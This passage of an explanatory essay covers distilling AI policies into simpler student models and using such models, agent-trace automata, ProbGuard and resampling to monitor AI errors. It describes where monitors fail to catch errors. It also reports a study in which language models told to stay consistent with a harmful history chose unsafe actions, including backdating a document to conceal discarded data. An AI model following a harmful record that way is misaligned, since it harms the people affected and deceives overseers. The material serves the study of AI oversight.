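| Codex (Zhao) | Grammar, news | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 (Pangakis and Wolken) | 14 social science tasks (median) | 59.2 | 58.6 |

The first three rows have the same task and kind of student, and the student's lead falls from 27 points to about one as the teacher improves. All these teachers are several generations old, and current models make fewer scattered errors for a student to remove.

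Pangakis and Wolken's results also show a student inheriting a bias. In the median task, GPT-4 applied the categories too freely. It found 80% of the texts that belonged in a category, but only 51% of the texts it put there belonged. The BERT students had the same fault, with figures of 74% and 50%. BERT models trained on 1,000 human labels applied the categories much more sparingly, with figures of 54% and 71%, so the students' bias came from GPT-4's labels rather than from a limitation of BERT.

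The same study tested whether noise in the labels mattered. GPT-4 labelled each text three times with sampling on. About 85% of the texts got the same label every time, and those labels were considerably more accurate than the others. Pangakis and Wolken trained BERT on 1,250 labels per task. When they dropped about 250 texts with inconsistent labels and trained it again, the average F1 fell by 0.4 points.

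That is roughly what the majority argument predicts, since removing scattered errors doesn't help a student that is already unaffected by them. But dropping the texts also took away a fifth of the training data, including many of the hard cases, which could have hidden a small benefit. Either way, the students trained on somewhat noisy labels matched GPT-4 but did not beat it, probably mostly because of the mistakes that GPT-4 made all three times.

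### Chess players outvoted

Students can gain more when they learn from many teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained neural networks to predict the next move in chess games people played on Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

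The networks had to play at a temperature close to zero, where they nearly always choose the move they rate most probable. At a temperature of 1, a network imitates the full range of human moves, including blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the average quality of such a mixture can't exceed that of the best player in it. Choosing the most probable move amounts to a vote among the players. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was more than 5 points in some positions, so much of the benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders.

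Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because the players it was trained on made similar mistakes. A player rated 1000 may be close to a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random slips. The moves in the third set of games were indeed less varied in positions common enough to compare. Another possible explanation is that networks of this size couldn't play much above 1500 without being given the board position, since the other two also stopped near that level.

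All three networks learned from many players, so the other players' moves could outweigh one player's preference for a bad opening. Goldberg's composite judge similarly cancelled out the habits of individual clinicians.

A small simulation in the same paper shows this more clearly. Five artificial experts sorted points with 100 coordinates into ten classes. Each expert used the correct weights plus its own random errors, which stayed the same for every point. The student was trained on 10,000 points, each labelled by a randomly chosen expert. It beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot from one another and the student always gave its most probable answer. Averaging the five sets of weights would have shrunk the errors to about 45% of their original size (one divided by the square root of five), because the errors differed at random between experts. With one expert, or five that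 shared the same errors, averaging wouldn't have shrunk the errors at all.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can outperform a single teacher that gives the best answer except when it picks at random, even if it picks at random most of the time. In a position with 30 legal moves, a teacher that picks at random 90% of the time still plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, so a student that always plays the teacher's most common move will play the best one. But if a teacher that was right just as often played the same tempting bad move whenever it went wrong, it would play that move 87% of the time, and the student would play it every time.

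Zhang and colleagues relate their work to "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a large language model learns from a smaller one and surpasses it. The larger model, like BERT in the naming tasks, starts with abilities its teacher lacks.

### Copying an AI that acts in many steps

In all the language tasks, the student's answer to one text did not affect which text came next. But when an AI or its student drives a car or plays a game, its actions affect what it sees next.

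Many such AIs are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. The simplest way to turn it into a decision tree is to run the network, record every situation and the action it output, and fit the tree to the record. Researchers call this procedure behavioural cloning, and it is the same one used to fit a model to refund decisions.

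Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why a close copy can still fail. A network that drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the record of its driving has no examples of what to do at the edge. If a tree trained on that record makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge, it is therefore likely to make another. A tree that errs in a share ε of the situations the network meets can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps.

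Suppose ε is 1% and a run lasts 100 steps. The tree would average one mistake per run if mistakes didn't affect later steps, and about 37 if it got every step wrong after its first mistake.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop added:

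1. Run the teacher, record its situations and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the earlier data and fit a new student to everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in a test.

The student now learns how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes. The number of extra mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square, unless one wrong action does lasting damage that even the teacher couldn't repair. Step 3 would be tedious for a human driver, but a network can do it a million times.

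### Spending branches where they matter

A small tree has to economise on branches, and DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in a method called VIPER. It gives each situation s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it first takes action a and then acts as usual. The weight is therefore the expected reward the teacher would lose by taking the worst possible action in s.

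In the cart-pole game, for instance, a player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The wrong push might lose 150 points of future reward when the pole is about to fall, but only 2 when it is upright. VIPER follows the same steps as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data in proportion to these losses, so the first situation appears 75 times as often as the second. The tree therefore uses its branches mainly for situations where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

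Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly at the table-tennis game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole. Because a tree is a list of explicit rules, the researchers could check by computer whether the tree for simplified Pong could ever lose. They found a case where it lost, and fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees don't give the best trade-off between size and performance.

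Bastani and colleagues also construct an example in which fidelity is misleading. One copy agrees with the teacher at nearly every step but earns no reward because it errs at the one point that matters, while another disagrees at a large share of steps and earns almost the full reward. A milder version of this problem can occur with refund decisions, where a fitted model that agrees with the AI on 98% of requests could disagree on all the requests for $3,000 televisions.

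VIPER is close to judgmental bootstrapping, but its tree gets some information about outcomes, which the shop's fitted model doesn't have. The teacher learned its estimates of future reward from actual rewards, and VIPER keeps the best of the trees it fits.

### When the tree matches the network

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They distilled existing networks into roughly 40,000 simpler policies, which were weighted sums, decision trees and very small neural networks. DAgger produced better students than behavioural cloning. The students almost always matched their teachers on classic control problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a simple spacecraft, but on average they did worse than their teachers on simulated walking robots and Atari video games.

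Among the students, small networks did best on the classic problems and trees did best on the Atari games. The number of inputs also mattered a great deal. Some fairly simple policies could win at Pong, which the researchers represented with 20 inputs, but none could solve Seaquest, a submarine game that needed 180.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared ten networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves (end points, each of which gives an action). These are six of the ten, with the average reward per run:

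| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft, engines on or off | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees match the networks on the simple tasks but score about half as high on the two robots. Ringer and Tokic think that 1,024 leaves were too few for the robots. A tree's output also jumps from one fixed action to another, but a robot's joints need finely graded forces. Because the networks generated all the training data, the trees may also have drifted into situations that the data didn't cover.

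A student that is too simple loses the teacher's skill along with its noise. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that methods like VIPER produce trees that perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the teacher well.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that DAgger's extra data can also make the tree less consistent with the teacher, because some of the added situations are ones the teacher would never meet, and they affect how the tree branches. The extra data is still worthwhile if the tree is going to replace the teacher. But a tree used only to flag the teacher's departures from its usual behaviour needs to be accurate in the situations the teacher actually meets, so plain behavioural cloning may be better.

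### Less noise or simpler behaviour

The tree clearly beat the network on only one task in the table, the spacecraft, where it scored 233 to the network's 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was "overfitted", meaning it had learned details that didn't hold up in new runs, and that the simpler tree generalised better. A more ordinary explanation is that the network may have picked its actions at random during the comparison, using the probabilities that its training algorithm, PPO, produces for each action. The tree would then have had an advantage because it always takes the usual action. Running the network again with its most probable action every time would show which explanation is right. A score near 233 would mean that the tree had only removed noise, while a score near 149 would suggest that the tree did better because it was simpler.

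A network that always takes the action it rates highest has no such noise to remove. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) took a network of a type that normally acts this way, trained to drive a weak car up a hill, and distilled it into decision trees. Each step loses one point, and the network averaged −154. Trees at least seven questions deep matched it or did slightly better. So a simpler policy may slightly outperform its teacher even when the teacher doesn't act randomly, though a difference this small could also be chance.

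Dahlin and colleagues' trees were still slow. Ringer and Tokic's network took about 101 steps on the same hill, and their tree took about 102. Dahlin and colleagues' network needed about 50 steps more than Ringer and Tokic's, and the trees trained on it copied its slow route, so simplifying the policy did not fix its main fault.

The best evidence that simplicity helps comes from Kohler and colleagues' results on Pong, where only students below a certain complexity could solve the game. For the spacecraft, simplifying the policy up to a point did not worsen its performance. The researchers interpret this as regularisation, in which limiting a model's complexity can stop it from learning accidents of its training data. They chose the best student of each type and retested it on 100 new runs, which guards against crediting a student for a lucky score.

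The evidence from pruning is weaker. Ringer and Tokic cut branches off their trees step by step and measured the reward after each cut. In a few cases, including a task called Acrobot, the reward rose for a while, sometimes above that of the original tree. For the spacecraft with adjustable engines, a tree with 126 leaves averaged 164 points and one with 32 leaves averaged 206. But the scores of individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 150 and 91, and some averages in a long, noisy series will rise by chance. The shop also couldn't use their most successful method without knowing which refunds were correct, because that method used the measured reward to decide which cuts to keep.

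In the language experiments, the students can't have beaten their teachers by removing ordinary sampling noise, because *LLMAAA* ran ChatGPT with sampling off and Zhao and colleagues used the teacher's single most likely output. The students must have smoothed out errors that depended on accidental features of each text, or drawn on knowledge of their own.

If the refund shop has some requests with known answers, it can test whether its student removes more than sampling noise. It would ask the AI about each request twenty times, take the most common answer, and compare the accuracy of those answers with the student's. If the two are equally accurate, the student probably removes little more than sampling noise, and the shop could get the same benefit by resampling. If the student is more accurate, the shop should also try rewording the requests, since the AI may be reacting to wording that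 isn't part of a simple student's input.

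## Fitted models used as monitors

The experiments so far have mostly measured how well a fitted model could replace the AI. Several researchers have directly tested whether departures from such a model indicate errors, first in dataset labels and more recently in agents that take many steps.

### Finding wrong labels

People who build datasets have a version of the refund shop's problem. Every example has a label, some of the labels are wrong, and nobody can afford to check them all. Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, trains a model on the labels themselves and then looks for labels that the model confidently contradicts. With the AI's refund decisions as the labels, it would work like this:

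1. Split the past decisions into five parts, fit a model to four of them and predict the fifth. Repeat until every request has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
2. Among the requests that the AI approved, average the predicted probability of approval. Suppose it is 0.80. Do the same for refusals, and suppose the average is 0.65.
3. Suspect a refusal if the model puts the probability of approval at 0.80 or more, and suspect an approval if it puts the probability of refusal at 0.65 or more.

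The separate thresholds account for the fact that a model may generally be more confident in one answer than the other. The first step is the same precaution Zhao and colleagues took when they had each student model relabel the half of the data it had not been trained on.

In a later study, Northcutt and two other colleagues ran the method on ten widely used test sets and paid people to check the labels it flagged. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with at least 3% of all labels by the researchers' estimate. The lift was therefore high, but its exact value is unknown because nobody checked the labels the method passed.

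Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct answer. The assumption holds if the AI wrongly refuses one valid request in ten, whatever the customer bought. Those refusals stand out among similar requests that it approved. But if the AI refuses every valid request for opened electronics, the model learns to predict those refusals confidently and flags none of them.

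Language models often break this assumption. Those Laubrock tested took long words as a sign of AI writing, and a model trained on their verdicts would mostly agree with those verdicts. Confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong, and its estimate would be too low for an AI with habits like these.

### Which of the two is right?

When the AI and its fitted model disagree, either one could be wrong, so it would help to know in advance which kinds of case the simple model handles well.

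In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) tried to predict this on 35 datasets. Their accurate model was a random forest, which averages 1,500 decision trees, and its substitute was a single small tree. A third model, the gate, used only the facts of a case to route it to one of the two. They counted a case as safe if the small tree's error exceeded the forest's by no more than a set tolerance. They then set the gate's threshold so that, with 90% confidence, no more than 20% of the cases it sent to the small tree would be unsafe.

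With a tolerance of zero, 43% of cases were safe, meaning the small tree did at least as well as the forest on them, but the gate could send it only 0.3% of cases. To stay within the 20% limit, the gate had to pick safe cases at more than five times the rate of unsafe ones, and it was barely better than guessing at telling them apart. With the loosest tolerance, it sent 66% of cases to the small tree. But 82% of cases were then safe, so sending every case would also have met the limit on average. The increase therefore came more from the looser tolerance than from the gate.

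The gate also had to learn from cases with known outcomes, and its guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from those. The refund shop has a little more information than the gate did, because it can see how far the AI and the fitted model disagree. But it probably won't find a simple rule for when to follow the fitted model instead of the AI.

### Mapping an agent's steps

An agent that repairs software or handles a customer's complaint leaves a record of every search, edit and message. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turned such records into automata for twelve public datasets. The construction is simple enough to do by hand:

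1. Replace each entry in the record with a short name for its type, such as "search" or "edit". The researchers wrote the naming rules for each dataset.
2. Draw one state for each type of step, plus a starting state.
3. Whenever one step follows another in the records, draw an arrow between their states and count how often it happens.
4. Delete any arrow that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

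The automaton's current state records only the agent's last step. For SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, the researchers grouped 175 different commands into 24 types of step, which gives 25 states. Building the automaton took about a tenth of a second.

The counts also show how unusual each step is. The estimated probability of a step is

P = (times it followed this state + 1) / (all steps that followed this state + number of types of step)

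and its *surprise* is −log₂ P, measured in bits. Adding 1 keeps the probability of a new step above zero.

Suppose the shop's AI is now an agent that can take eight types of step. After looking up an order, it checked the returns policy 150 times, wrote to the customer 42 times and sent a refund 8 times. After an order lookup, checking the policy therefore has a probability of 151/208 and a surprise of 0.5 bits, while sending a refund has a probability of 9/208 and a surprise of 4.5 bits. A step that never followed an order lookup has a surprise of 7.7 bits. A whole run can be scored by its average surprise, its most surprising step, or the change between its first and second halves.

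Agents' steps follow quite regular patterns. On SWE-agent, knowing the previous step lowers the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06, roughly equivalent to going from four or five equally likely steps to two.

### Unusual runs and failing runs

Flagging unusual runs helps catch errors only if those runs fail more often than others. Cho and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

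The share of steps that fit the automaton predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. But when the researchers replaced 10% of the steps in normal runs with random ones, the same measure identified the altered runs with an AUROC of at least 0.917. The automaton is good at detecting scrambled behaviour, but agents that fail usually still search, edit and test in an ordinary order.

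Scores based only on step probabilities performed inconsistently. One score compared each run with the usual steps of successful runs and of failed runs. It achieved 0.452 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.719 on SWE-smith, another set of coding runs.

A broader score, built without information about which runs had failed, combined impossible steps with unusual amounts of time in each state, unusual endings, looping and length. It reached 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith. On SWE-agent, the most useful component was how the run ended, which is known too late to stop the run. The ten most unusual SWE-agent runs all failed, but so did 84% of SWE-agent runs overall. On SWE-smith, only two of the ten most unusual runs failed, about as many as expected from picking ten at random.

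The often-quoted higher figures, 0.799 on SWE-agent and up to 0.941 on telecom customer service, come from a predictor trained on runs with known results. It combined surprise with details such as message length and the number of errors in each state, using weights fitted to those results. In Dawes's terms it is an actuarial model, and a business can't build one without knowing which past runs failed.

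Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that follows a run as it happens and flags agents that loop too much or visit too few different states. On SWE-agent, it flagged 95.5% of the failing runs, on average about a third of the way through, with a precision of 85.9%. But because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging every run would give a higher F1 score (0.914) than the monitor's 0.904, and the monitor's lift was only 1.02.

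At those percentages, the monitor would flag 937 of 1,000 runs, including 132 of the 157 successful ones. A company that stopped every flagged run would save a lot of computing but lose most of the agent's successes.

The results are better with a stricter limit on looping. Here the monitor uses only the "cycle rate", which measures how much an agent returns to earlier states. The last two columns are calculated from the failure rate of 84.3%.

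| Flag if the cycle rate exceeds | Precision | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 72% | 1.02 |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% | 1.07 |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% | 1.13 |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% | 1.19 |

At the strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failures. That is only about 38 flags in a test set of 400 runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. The lift looks poor in every row because it can't exceed 1.19 when 84% of runs fail. The two middle columns are more informative and show that looping distinguishes failing runs from successful ones.

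It is less clear that the flagged runs depart from the agent's usual behaviour. The researchers took the thresholds from the training runs, and about 70% of those runs exceeded the lowest threshold. Looping at that level is normal for this agent, which usually fails. Only the strictest threshold, which about 10% of training runs exceeded, picks out unusual behaviour.

The full monitor did somewhat better on airline customer service, with a lift of 1.27. Its lift was 0.95 on retail customer service, and it flagged every run on SWE-smith.

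### Predicting danger

A run can be typical of an agent and still end badly, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses past runs to estimate what usually follows from the agent's current situation.

One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert writes yes-or-no questions about the situation (is the stove on? is the robot in the kitchen?), defines which situations are unsafe, and rules out impossible changes from one to another. The program then counts how often each situation followed another in past runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, so the program gives that change a probability of 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the current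 one.

Suppose the robot is out of the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it has a 70% chance of returning in time, a 20% chance of staying out and a 10% chance of breaking the ten-minute rule. If u is the probability that it eventually breaks the rule, and a return ends the danger, then

u = 0.10 + 0.20u

so u = 0.125, and the robot has an 87.5% chance of staying safe. With the threshold at 90%, the monitor raises a flag before anything has gone wrong, even if the robot always behaves this way.

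That gives ProbGuard a way to catch stable errors, which a surprise score would not flag, because the expert's definition of "unsafe" supplies part of the criterion. The refund shop could do the same for rules it can state exactly, such as never sending money before looking up the order. It couldn't write such a rule for the harder question of whether the customer deserves the refund, because answering that is the AI's job.

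In tests on simulated cars, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. The warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to almost 39 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold. The cars' software combined neural networks with hand-written logic and did not include a language model. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than they would need to formally guarantee the probabilities.

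Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for ordinary agent records and report an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own predictor. The comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage because their version lacked the expert-written questions that give the method much of its strength. It also used only the types of steps, while their predictor used message lengths and error rates as well.

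### Withholding answers

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor with no learned parts on agents that answered questions using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The monitor withheld an answer if the agent ran into two tool errors or the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers. This lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding a third at random would have lowered it to 37.1%.

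Even the remaining advantage disappeared under better scoring. The earlier figures counted an answer as correct if it shared some words with a reference text. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks by checking which tools the agent had called and whether the answer matched their results. The monitor had withheld 186 answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, compared with about 130 expected if the 186 tasks had been picked at random. Some of this shortfall may be due to chance, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero differed on about 15% of the correctness labels. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor was beneficial.

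The monitor also missed a serious kind of error. Gurram intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%. The rule about tool errors fired in 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones.

Cho and colleagues' automata would miss this error too, because looking up the weather in Manchester is the same type of step as looking it up in London. In the shop's records, sending a customer $4,000 would look the same as sending $40, unless someone had included the amount in the step's name. Comparing the details of each call with the customer's request would be more direct and would need no fitted model.

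These monitors differ a good deal in how much they take from the AI's own record:

| Monitor | Learned from past behaviour | Learned from known outcomes | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | A model of the labels, and its thresholds | Nothing | The possible labels |
| Automaton with surprise scores | Which step follows which, and how often | Nothing | Rules for naming steps |
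| Failure predictor built on the automaton | The same map and counts | How much each feature matters | Rules for naming steps, and the list of features |
| ProbGuard | Probabilities of moving between situations | Nothing | The situations, impossible moves, safety rule and threshold |
| Tool-use monitor | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

### Resampling as the alternative

Resampling measures an AI's noise directly, without cues, naming rules or a record of past decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, the shop can compare the AI's answer with the majority of several further answers. Free text needs another step, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form, semantic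 entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of positions that Graham and colleagues used.

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the AI's policy is wrong in 100 cases and 5% of decisions flip at random. If the shop asks nine more times about each request, the majority answer almost always matches the policy. Flagging the original decisions that differ from the majority then catches the same 50 decisions as a perfect model of the policy would, and 45 of them are errors. Asking only once more takes fewer queries but is less precise, because the two answers differ on 95 requests and the original is wrong in only half of those. Either way, resampling misses the errors that come from the policy, just as a fitted model does.

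The cruder fitted model, which did not account for 100 exceptions, needed 140 flags to find 40 errors. Resampling is clearly better if the AI's errors are random from one sample to the next. It also raises no false alarm over the burnt kettle refund, because the AI approves it nearly every time. But when the wording of a message causes an error, all ten answers to that message may be wrong, while a fitted model that ignores wording can still flag the decision.

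In Pangakis and Wolken's data, the labels that GPT-4 changed between runs were less accurate than the others, which gives some support to resampling. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Gurram compared their monitors with resampling, so this comparison is based on arithmetic.

Gurram's monitor took about seven millionths of a second per run, while the language model took a median of 3.6 seconds, so running the model nine more times would take over half a minute. To be checked this way, an agent that sends emails or money would have to draft its next step several times and carry out only one of the drafts.

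The shop can also combine the two methods by resampling only the decisions that the fitted model flags. In the example, it would collect nine more answers to each of the 140 flagged requests, or 1,260 in total. For 95 of these requests, the AI was correctly applying an exception, so the majority agrees with its first answer and the shop drops the flag. That leaves 45 flags, of which 40 are errors. Resampling every decision would have taken 9,000 new answers and found only five more errors.

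### What to do with a flag

The two-stage check also gives the shop a better answer to replace the AI's. If the shop uses the majority answer in those 45 cases, it fixes 40 errors and introduces 5, so total errors fall from 140 to 105. Using the fitted model's answer in all 140 flagged cases would instead raise the total to 200.

Asking again works best if the AI starts afresh, without seeing its first answer, which might influence the second. If the error is part of the AI's policy, asking again doesn't help and the AI needs new information. ProbGuard provides some by adding a warning to the agent's instructions that states the safety rule, the current situation and the predicted risk. With a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the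 agent completed fewer tasks than with the warnings.

The alternative is to pass the case to a person. Cho and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and a looser one for alerting a human operator. That is reasonable in principle, but their looser threshold for SWE-agent also flags 72% of the successful runs. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

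Whichever response it chooses, the shop should also have the reviewer check a random sample of unflagged decisions. Without that sample, the shop can't tell whether the flags find errors any better than chance. The tool-use monitor came to look useful because no one had made this comparison. The unflagged decisions are also the only ones in the review where the reviewer could find errors that the AI and its fitted model share.

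### When the AI changes

When an update changes an AI's policy, the fitted model still describes the old version, so it flags the new version's improvements along with its mistakes. For example, if the update stops the AI from penalising customers who opened the package, the model will flag many of the AI's better decisions.

Cho and colleagues made a similar measurement on customer-service tasks that four language models had all attempted. An automaton fitted to one model's runs could replay 96% to 99% of another model's, because the tools and the tasks largely determine which step can follow which. Updating a model may therefore produce hardly any steps that the automaton rules out. The models differed instead in how often they took each step.

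The failure predictors' performance dropped more. Their average AUROC was 0.877 on the language model they had been trained on and 0.786 on the others. For airline tasks, it fell from 0.926 to 0.773, and the worst pairing scored 0.56, not much better than guessing.

A change in the number of flags can reveal an update that the supplier never announced. If the shop normally gets 50 flags per 1,000 requests, chance will rarely push the number above 65, so a rate of 90 per 1,000 in one week would mean that something had changed. The customers might have changed rather than the AI, though, especially after a big sale.

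The shop can run a few hundred stored requests through the new version of the AI and compare its answers with the old ones. It can then refit the model the same day, which would be impossible with a new employee. But refitting makes the new version's behavior the norm, including any new bias. Before refitting, a person should review the requests where the two versions disagree and judge them by the shop's refund rules, not by the old answers.

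If the shop overwrites the AI's answers in its record with corrected ones and fits the next model to them, that model will partly imitate the previous monitor. The shop can avoid this by keeping the original answers in a separate column.

### Consistency with a bad record

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) shows that when a decision departs from an AI's past practice, pointing this out to the AI and asking it to be consistent can go very badly if the past practice was harmful.

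Rodríguez Salgado gave 17 language models 100 short scenarios. Each scenario included a history of three harmful actions and four options for the next action, two safe and two unsafe. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe option. When Rodríguez Salgado also told the models, in one added sentence, that their behaviour must stay consistent with the strategy in the prior history, the same four chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of the scenarios.

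In one scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. With neutral instructions, 16 of the 17 models handed it over. With the extra sentence, 13 switched to an unsafe option, and nine of those chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned.

The sentence did little harm by itself, since no model chose an unsafe option more than 8% of the time when all three past actions were safe. Models differed in how many unsafe past actions it took to change their choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unsafe choices rose from 4% to 100% after one unsafe action, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 3% or less after one and reached 76% after two. Smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose safe options, with GPT-5.4 nano choosing an unsafe one in 7% of the scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14%.

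The models made single choices, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, and Rodríguez Salgado wrote both the histories and the harm scores. The added sentence was a direct order, so the models may have been obeying the operator more than following the record. Even with neutral instructions, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe option 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%, although Gemini's figure fell to 47% when the options were rearranged.

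A monitor could put an AI under the same pressure. Suppose the shop's AI has wrongly refused refunds for damaged kettles all year and then correctly approves one. The fitted model flags the approval, and the AI gets an automatic message saying that it normally refuses such requests and should reconsider. If the AI reverses its decision, the monitor has turned a correct decision into an error, and the model won't flag the new refusal because it matches the AI's past decisions. A safer message would include the shop's refund rules and leave out the AI's past decisions.
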